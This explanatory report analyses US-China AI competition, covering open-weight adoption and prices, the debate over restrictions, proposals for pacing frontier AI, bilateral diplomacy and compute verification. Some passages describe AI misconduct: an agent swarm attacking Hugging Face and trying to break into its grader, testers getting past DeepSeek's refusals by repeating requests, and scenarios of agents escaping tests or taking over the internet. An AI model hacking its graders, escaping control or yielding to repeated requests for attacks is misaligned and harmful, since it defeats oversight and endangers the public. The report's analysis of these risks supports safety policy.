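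In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen. Fortune (2026) reported that these came in the past six months, while *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, described them as the total to date across all platforms. CCPIT's description fits other counts better. Hugging Face alone recorded about 2 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

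A download is only a request for a file, so download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Automated software tests may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for all its staff counts once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the frontier, account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Among large models, two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did exceptionally well for their size, and DeepSeek V3.2 did poorly.

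China's share also depends on what is counted. The Decoder cites a Stanford analysis that gave Chinese developers 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of the Americans' 15.8%. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the year to March 2026, and Lambert and Brand's totals imply 56%. China grew quickly between the first two periods, but Lambert and Brand also leave out image models and most of the copies that individuals modify and repost. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) removes duplicate downloads and puts users without an affiliation in a separate group, which had 38.7% of the total. Many of those users adapt other developers' models, so a count by country can miss a model's Chinese origin.

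Derivatives, which are models made by modifying existing ones, are better evidence of use because making one takes work. Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023, according to Lambert and Brand. By the summer, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba claims twice as many Qwen derivatives. Many derivatives are probably experiments that nobody else uses, since about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

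Chinese models are also the usual choice for researchers who need open weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of open-weight use in research papers that used a single family of models. Academics have small budgets and often need to examine a model's weights, so their choices are a poor guide to what businesses buy.

### Traffic and spending

Marketplaces record how much text each model processes, which is a closer measure of actual use. In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese. The lead was already large in the week of the Harvard forum,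 with 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, according to Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026).

American companies contribute to this traffic. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the 60% figure, which is for July. Forkast put the Chinese share that month at 46%.

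However, OpenRouter's data leaves out most of the market, including the services that AI companies sell directly, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that organisations run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers also probably care more about price than most, since they chose a marketplace that makes prices easy to compare.

The shift is smaller in broader spending data. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a company that tracks its customers' spending. Among Ramp's American business customers that buy AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open-weight models in July, up from 4.5% in January. These figures leave out companies that host the models themselves and count a company that tries such a platform once the same as one that relies on it.

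The American company Vercel runs a gateway that connects its customers' applications to AI models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the share of the gateway's tokens going to four Chinese open-weight labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models reached a record 62% on 22 August, and that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers were running one in June.

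Spending looks very different from traffic. The table combines Vercel's July data, OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), and an August analysis by Fortune (2026) of OpenRouter's data.

| Models | Marketplace and date | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese open-weight labs | Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | Vercel, July 2026 | 30% | 65% |
| All open-weight models | OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% to 78% | Just over 25% |
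| Anthropic | OpenRouter, August 2026 | About 12% | Roughly half |

AI agents account for much of the traffic. An agent re-reads its instructions, files and earlier results at every step, so in October the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a person's. Token counts therefore exaggerate how much useful work the cheap models do. Spending understates it, because a cheap model adds little to the total even when it does a job well. Even so, Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code and still spend nearly two thirds of their money with the most expensive supplier, so they evidently think some work is worth the price of a frontier model.

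Government use is much harder to count than company use, and most of the company data come from American businesses. Hugging Face notes that open weights appeal to governments because governments can adapt the models to local data and run them on hardware subject to their own laws. A government that wants this could adopt Qwen or develop its own model. South Korea, for example, has chosen five companies to build competitive domestic models. There is least evidence for developing countries, where Bajraktari's playbook would matter most.

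### How much cheaper the Chinese models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared what pairs of models cost to run on the same cyber tests. It used the developers' list prices to calculate the cost of one attempt to attack a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, and the cost of shorter tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Cost per million tokens | Cost per short task |
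|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $0.85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $0.46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $0.85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.01 | $0.28 |

On the long runs, GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as Claude, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 cost 40% as much as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek cost a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5, though these costs are comparable only within each pair. DeepSeek's smaller advantage on the short tasks suggests it needed more tokens to reach the same answer.

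These savings apply only to work that the cheaper model can do. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was itself behind the frontier, so its $1.19 bought less. At Kimi K3's success rate in the same network, a user would need about ten attempts for each completed attack, compared with about one and a half for the best closed models. K3 would therefore be cheaper only if each attempt cost less than about a sixth as much.

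It probably won't be that cheap, given Moonshot's launch price of $3 per million tokens. That price isn't directly comparable with Claude's $0.85 in the table, because agents mostly re-read text that the host has already stored, and hosts charge much less for that. On OpenRouter, new input costs nearly eight times as much as stored input.

K3's size also makes it expensive to run. Even if each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes only half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 18 Nvidia H100 chips have in total. Most users will pay a company that owns such hardware. Competition among those companies should push the price down, though CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) notes that K3's licence places a commercial condition on companies that earn more than $20 million from selling access to models.

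The Chinese price advantage in July depended on which models a buyer compared. According to Forkast, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5, about 36 times as much. The difference was smaller for GPT-5-Nano, one of OpenAI's small models. On Vercel's gateway, its average token cost a sixth of the overall average and V4 Flash's cost a sixteenth, so GPT-5-Nano cost less than three times as much as V4 Flash. Among stronger models the difference could be slight: Tunguz, a technology investor, calculated that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2.

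Open-weight models were still cheaper on average in late November. If closed models take nearly three quarters of the spending on OpenRouter with 22% to 27% of the tokens, their average token costs roughly eight to ten times as much as an open-weight one. This comparison includes open-weight models from every country, but Chinese ones dominate the traffic. The saving comes largely from small, fast models. Four models with "Flash" in their names, two from DeepSeek and one each from Z.ai and Tencent, processed about 92% of the tokens that Yicai Global credited to the six leading Chinese models.

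The best Chinese models offer a much smaller discount. On Vercel's gateway in July, K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and at least as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. They were also the first open-weight models to win a meaningful share of spending. So as Chinese labs get closer to the frontier, they earn more but lose much of their price advantage.

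### What wide use would give China

Revenue is the most obvious gain and the one that open weights weaken most, because other companies can sell access to the same model. By November, 131 companies were serving models on OpenRouter, often several for the same one. Moonshot's share of spending on Vercel's gateway quadrupled in July but was still only 2.3%. Chinese companies earn much more where their products lead the market, as in video, where they took about 70% of spending on the gateway. Vercel doesn't count ByteDance, whose Seedance model led that market, as an open-weight lab.

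Wide use could also improve the models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a feedback loop in which adoption helps Chinese labs develop their models, and better models attract more users. Labs can learn from derivatives that people publish, but they learn much less from a bank that runs Qwen on its own servers. The loop should work best when customers use a Chinese company's own service, where the company can see what they ask and where the model fails.

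Influence over standards may last longer. Developers who build on Qwen write tools for it, learn how it behaves and teach others to use it. Hugging Face reports that Chinese labs are releasing open models with explicit support for Chinese chips, although most models still work best on Nvidia's. If that changed, a country that had adopted Chinese models would find it easier to buy Chinese chips too.

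China might gain some influence over what people read, for instance if a model avoids subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Anyone can test an open-weight model for this behaviour, and users can retrain the model to remove it, but many organisations won't bother, especially if they use the model to sort invoices or write code, where politics rarely comes up. The concern is greater for schools, news services and public information. The adoption figures don't separate these uses from others, so they don't measure political influence.

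Dependence would also be weak, because nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Users still need new releases, since activity around a new open model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, but they can switch to other models quickly. Meta's models had 37% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025 and had dropped out of the monthly top ten a year later, according to Lambert and Brand's data. China could lose its current lead in the same way if its labs fell behind or stopped publishing their weights.

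Beijing has some influence over whether Chinese models stay open. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI technology, but the draft exempts open-source technology. This suggests that the government still sees more to gain from spreading Chinese models than from holding them back. It could narrow the exemption before or after the rules take effect, and a lab that kept its next model closed might lose the exemption. Foreign companies that had counted on a steady supply of free Chinese models would then have to look elsewhere.

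### The American argument over restrictions

In July 2026, around the release of K3, twenty-five companies signed an open letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, argued that such restrictions would push innovation abroad and let China dominate the field. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, recounted in his interview with McGuire.

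Commercial interests probably influence both positions. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and, like OpenAI and Google, publishes such models itself. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, as Vercel points out, has none in the lowest price range, so customers who want to cut costs sharply have to switch to another provider.

The safety concern is nevertheless well founded. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban users. AISI explains that the company permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights, and that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards were weak even without such changes. It occasionally refused the institute's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

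Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a broader version of the argument in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that most AI policy ideas assume a few companies control the powerful models, so a government can intervene through those companies, and that releasing a model like K3 removes that control. He also expected "a vast range of positive effects", including a boom in new businesses, and thought K3 looked brittle outside the tests its developers had published. McGuire told Froman that the risks could become significant once open-weight models reach the level of Claude Mythos, which can hack companies on its own.

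McGuire said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general and that officials were concerned with Chinese models, most of which happen to be open. Froman said the administration was reportedly weighing whether to ban them outright. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists this question as one of three facing the government, along with how tightly to control access to American frontier models and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the newspaper.

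A ban on Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse. It could stop law-abiding American companies from buying or hosting them, but people would still have the copies they have already downloaded, and criminals would ignore the ban. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous. The case for a ban is stronger if the aim is to protect American companies' revenue or to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, though a rule covering only those systems would achieve the second aim with much less disruption.

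A ban on American hosts offering Chinese models would probably do only moderate harm to American users, since they could switch to GPT-5-Nano or to an American open-weight model such as GPT-OSS. The effect abroad could be worse for Washington. Many foreign customers can now use a Chinese model through an American host, which keeps the fees and the data out of Chinese hands. After a ban, customers who still wanted these models would have more reason to use a Chinese company's cloud.

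## Whether the two countries can slow down or agree on safety

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI safety and to set up an emergency channel for incidents, but not to slow down. Sullivan predicted roughly this at Harvard, although the diplomacy he expected had already begun when he spoke. An agreement to slow down would require each country to check what the other was doing with its chips, and engineers are still testing the tools for that. The United States could slow down without China, but its short lead limits how long it could do so without falling behind.

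### Why each side might race against its own interests

Sullivan warned of a "race to the bottom", meaning that both countries could end up with an outcome neither wants. A simple game shows how this could happen. Each government can either take safety steps that slow its companies or let them race. The table gives invented scores for the four outcomes, with the American score first.

| | China takes care | China races |
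|---|---|---|
| The United States takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China takes care, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by taking care. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither government is reckless, as long as each fears losing more than it fears the technology.

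The result depends on the score of 4 for racing alone. A country that races might lose control of its own AI, so racing alone might be worth only 2. Each country would then prefer to take care as long as the other did, and would race only if it expected the other to. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* argues that as the risks become more obvious, this "assurance dilemma" could become the main obstacle to slowing the race.

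In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating on an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. In an assurance dilemma, good evidence that the other side is complying may be enough.

### Ted Cruz and the killer robots

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has made his remark about killer robots at least twice. He first made it on his podcast, *Verdict*, in a conversation with Elon Musk. Fox Business described the conversation as recent in a May 2025 article, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Cruz asked Musk how likely machines were to take over the world, as in the Terminator films. Musk put the odds at "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years, according to GovTech.

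Cruz answered that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. He introduced the remark by saying that the country was in a race with China, then asked Musk whether America was winning, according to PolitiQuote's automated transcript, *We're in a race to win AI*.

Cruz repeated it to Politico on 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to RT en Español's *Si van a ser robots asesinos, que sean estadounidenses* (2026), a Russian state media report, Cruz said the United States could not pause because China was going at full speed. He said most technology leaders put the American lead at about six months, so if the government shut the industry down, China would catch up in that time and then leave America far behind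 and unable to defend itself.

Cruz also called Coxon's warning frightening and said that real risks of catastrophic harm would require rules and limits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* presents him as wanting both to speed up AI development and to manage its risks. He therefore accepts Sullivan's estimate of the lead and part of his case for guardrails, but not the idea of stopping while China continues. In *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, Nellis (2026), who founded and sold an AI company, took the remark as a case for letting the industry do as it likes and suggested that "maybe we shouldn't build killer robots at all."

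Sullivan's reply that American and Chinese killer robots are no different works best in the original context of Cruz's remark, a discussion with Musk about machines that had escaped human control. Those machines would be equally dangerous whichever country had built them. The reply works less well for weapons that soldiers control, because it matters which country the soldiers serve. Sullivan himself wants the American military to adopt new technology quickly enough to deter a war over Taiwan. In the terms of the game, Cruz still sees a large prize for winning with dangerous technology, while Sullivan thinks losing control would destroy most of the prize.

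### What "pacing the frontier" means

The phrase was in use before Sullivan spoke. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* reports that on 28 July 2026, staff at the major AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Over 1,300 employees signed the request, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

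Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Puel (2026) published the French text in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* on 12 September, about three weeks before the Harvard forum. Sullivan could not have been responding to Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which came out in November. The Harvard Crimson's account does not connect Sullivan's use of the phrase to the first essay or to the employees' letter.

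In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to control them. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

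Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
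2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The November essay turns much of this into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants Washington to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had called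 for similar steps across the rest of the industry.

Congress may be slower to act. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported six days before the forum that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Without government support, companies that agreed to slow down together could be accused of breaking competition law.

### Objections to Amodei's plan

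The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX quickly endorsed the first essay, which made some critics more suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition could cause a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argued that slowing frontier AI development protects the leader from competitors.

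Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf, because a law would bind Anthropic too and leave less to the companies' discretion. They do less to answer Trent, because the leading company would keep its lead if every company slowed equally.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the plan requires too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls even the best safety practices Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company's strategy encourages other companies to race too. He still supports several of Amodei's demands, including bills to tighten chip controls.

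In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises the objection most relevant to China. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how better AI models would give a country military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

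Amodei promised in September that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic also urges policymakers to "lock in that lead" with tighter controls on chips and distillation. Chinese officials who read both could reasonably conclude that the company wants them to agree to stay behind. That would make them less willing to sign an agreement, even if Amodei's fears about the technology are sincere.

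### What would happen to the gap if America slowed

If China refuses an agreement, American companies could still slow down together. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer argue that the usual estimates of the gap are a poor guide to this choice. They ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down.

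Their answer depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Some of it comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as assistants. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks relatively easy to reduce, although the evidence on how much it contributes is weak.

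Suppose, using invented numbers, that China is six months behind, that both countries normally make a month's progress every month, and that American companies then stop. If none of China's progress depends on new American advances, China catches up in six months. If half of it does, Chinese labs move at half speed and need 12 months. The table adds a case in which the United States slows to half speed instead of stopping.

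| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American advances | Months to catch up if America pauses | Months to catch up if America halves its speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 |
| Half | 12 | 24 |
| Three quarters | 24 | 48 |

If America slows down, its lead lasts L ÷ ((1 − d) × (1 − s)) months, where L is the lead in months, d is the share of China's progress that depends on America's, and s is America's speed as a fraction of normal. The dependent share slows along with America, so the lead lasts longer than it would if China's progress were independent.

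Slowing down makes the American lead last longer than pausing does, but it doesn't provide more extra time for safety work. If half of China's progress depends on American progress, a 12-month pause would use up a six-month lead, and so would 24 months at half speed. Both delay American progress by 12 months, which equals the lead divided by the home-grown share of China's progress.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In this example, a six-month lead would provide one year only if half of China's progress depended on new American advances, and two years only if three quarters did. A ten-month lead, the upper end of the estimate for early December, would provide 20 months if half of China's progress depended on those advances.

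Several things could change these numbers:

- Chinese labs could keep learning from American models that are already on sale. They might reach today's American frontier almost as fast as before and slow down only when they had nothing better to copy.
- Smuggled chips would keep arriving during an American pause, unless Washington stopped them. Stricter enforcement would slow China further and lengthen the time available.
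- If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, neither country would make steady progress, and a lead could disappear or grow within weeks.
- American companies might have stronger models that they had not released, in which case China would have further to go.

The existing models are the biggest problem for an optimistic reading. Even if China depended heavily on American advances, it could catch up in about six months, though it would then find it harder to move ahead.

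Cruz's warning matches the first row of the table, in which China catches up with a paused America in six months. But the United States could resume when Chinese models came close, provided it could measure their progress accurately and its companies could restart quickly. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei's response to the worry about China is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Given the numbers above, that is plausible for a slowdown of several months. A slowdown of years would require either that China take part or that it depend on America much more than anyone has shown it does.

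### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security.

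Sullivan concedes that the statement might look like an easy win. Neither government had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise required little of them, and it included no way to check compliance. But it showed that two rivals could name a specific use of AI that both rejected. Sullivan had already seen some diplomacy work when he forecast more of it.

AI then lost prominence. It drew little of the leaders' attention when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). By 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, both since May, probably did more to revive the subject than any change in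 the gap.

The two presidents began their talks at the White House on 24 September. WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026) listed AI safeguards among the subjects, alongside trade and the war in Iran. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the presidents agreed to set up the channel and to keep working on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

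Brookings describes a formal bilateral dialogue on AI, which gives officials time to discuss risks and possible rules, and an emergency channel for fast warnings about incidents. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, for example, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent retaliation, even if the two governments had agreed on nothing else.

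Amodei praised the White House for establishing what he called an incident reporting hotline, citing its official summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*. Reporting incidents could require more openness than using an emergency hotline, because a government would have to admit failures the other side had not noticed. The hotline's value will depend on which incidents the two countries think they have to report.

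On 23 November, Brookings discussed how the two governments were "moving forward" with both arrangements, which suggests they were still working out the details. Four days earlier, the American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips had taken effect. Washington was setting up safety talks with Beijing while making it harder for Chinese labs to compete. The two policies can coexist, but each new restriction gives Beijing a reason to demand something in return for cooperating on safety.

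Sullivan predicted that the period would not pass without "something happening in the way of diplomacy". Taken literally, his prediction had already come true ten days before he spoke. If he meant an agreement that changes what either country builds, he could still prove right or wrong, and the channel and dialogue make such an agreement only somewhat more likely.

### Whether China is ready for a pacing agreement

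Chinese official statements support AI safety in principle but put equal treatment first. People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) carries the state news agency Xinhua's account of Xi's September state visit to the United States, his first in 11 years. It opens with the two presidents' agreement to build a relationship "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity".

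Beijing had been more specific before. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries and unilateral measures that hold back other countries' AI. After the 2024 Geneva talks, China's foreign ministry said its officials had objected there to American restrictions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology.

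Amodei wants to combine pacing with export controls, which is nearly the opposite of what is requested in these statements. Beijing would have to accept limits on its models while Washington kept restricting China's access to chips. Sullivan was probably right that China was not ready for such an agreement.

The terms of a slowdown could also favour one side. If both countries halved their pace of AI development, China would take twice as long to close the gap. If they instead capped AI ability near today's American frontier, China could catch up within months while American companies waited. Washington would probably prefer the slower pace and Beijing the cap, so if China refused one proposal, it might still accept the other.

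Some evidence suggests that Beijing might be more willing to slow down than Sullivan thinks. Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the common belief that China would refuse to do so, and Chan argues that the Chinese government cares more about using AI than about being first to AGI. A government with those priorities would lose less from a limit on the most capable models. But the minutes attributed to DeepSeek's investor meeting describe plans for AI that improves itself, which a pacing agreement would need to limit.

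As The Harvard Crimson paraphrased it, Sullivan's remark concerned only China's readiness, but the United States may not have been ready either. Senators could not agree on domestic safety rules that autumn, and Cruz, whose committee would handle much of any AI bill, opposed stopping while China continued. China would have little reason to make concessions for an agreement that Congress might not support.

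### What verification would need

Each government would want proof that the other was complying with an agreement. A United Nations brief (2025) describes verification of frontier AI as a way to confirm claims about how a developer trains, tests and uses its systems, and how much compute it has. The checks would have to avoid exposing a company's secrets or weakening its security.

Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools, gives three examples of claims that a pacing agreement might need to check:

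- A group of chips is only running models, not training them.
- The model that a company uses for its own AI research is a particular version that has passed agreed tests.
- A training run is using the code and data that the parties agreed on.

Amodo is building a pilot system that checks such claims by repeating some of the work. A device on the network cables records the data the chips send and receive. Inspectors choose some of the recorded tasks at random, run them again on a machine they trust, and compare the results. If the results don't match, the chips may have been doing something other than what their owner declared.

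Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a company falsified its records for 1% of its tasks, and checking a task always exposed a false record, inspectors who checked 500 tasks at random would have only a 0.7% chance of missing every false record (0.99^500). In practice, chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors would also have to tell harmless differences from cheating.

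Other tools would cover what this method misses. Power meters can show whether chips are doing more work than their owner says, and proof that a chip's memory has been erased makes it harder to hide a model there. Amodo reports that another company, Lucid Computing, is testing such methods on servers with Nvidia H100 chips. A government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. Amodo and Lucid would both benefit from government spending on verification, so the published failures will be better evidence than the companies' confidence in the methods.

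Undeclared chips are much harder to deal with. About 32,000 H100s, just over 1% of China's estimated compute, could train a strong model in three months. They would need roughly 45 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use. The uncertainty in the number of smuggled chips is far larger than 32,000, and even the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

AI Frontiers compares verifying an AI agreement with verifying nuclear treaties, which depend on monitoring uranium and the plants that enrich it. Advanced chips resemble uranium in some ways, because few factories can make them and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. But according to Kaplan of Anthropic, better algorithms have recently contributed more to AI progress than extra compute. An agreement that only counted chips would not cover much of what makes models more capable, and algorithms are hard to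 monitor because a researcher can memorize them. Inspectors would also need access to the models, which both governments guard closely.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of this access inside American companies. It's hard to imagine Anthropic admitting Chinese inspectors on the same terms, or DeepSeek admitting American ones. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and rely on technical checks to persuade the other. Amodei expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to remain part of any scheme.

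The two governments could start preparing before they agree on any limits. IFP recommends using the bilateral dialogue to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking their size. A similar trial on a few racks of chips would let each country find out how easily the other could cheat, and neither would have to slow down to take part.
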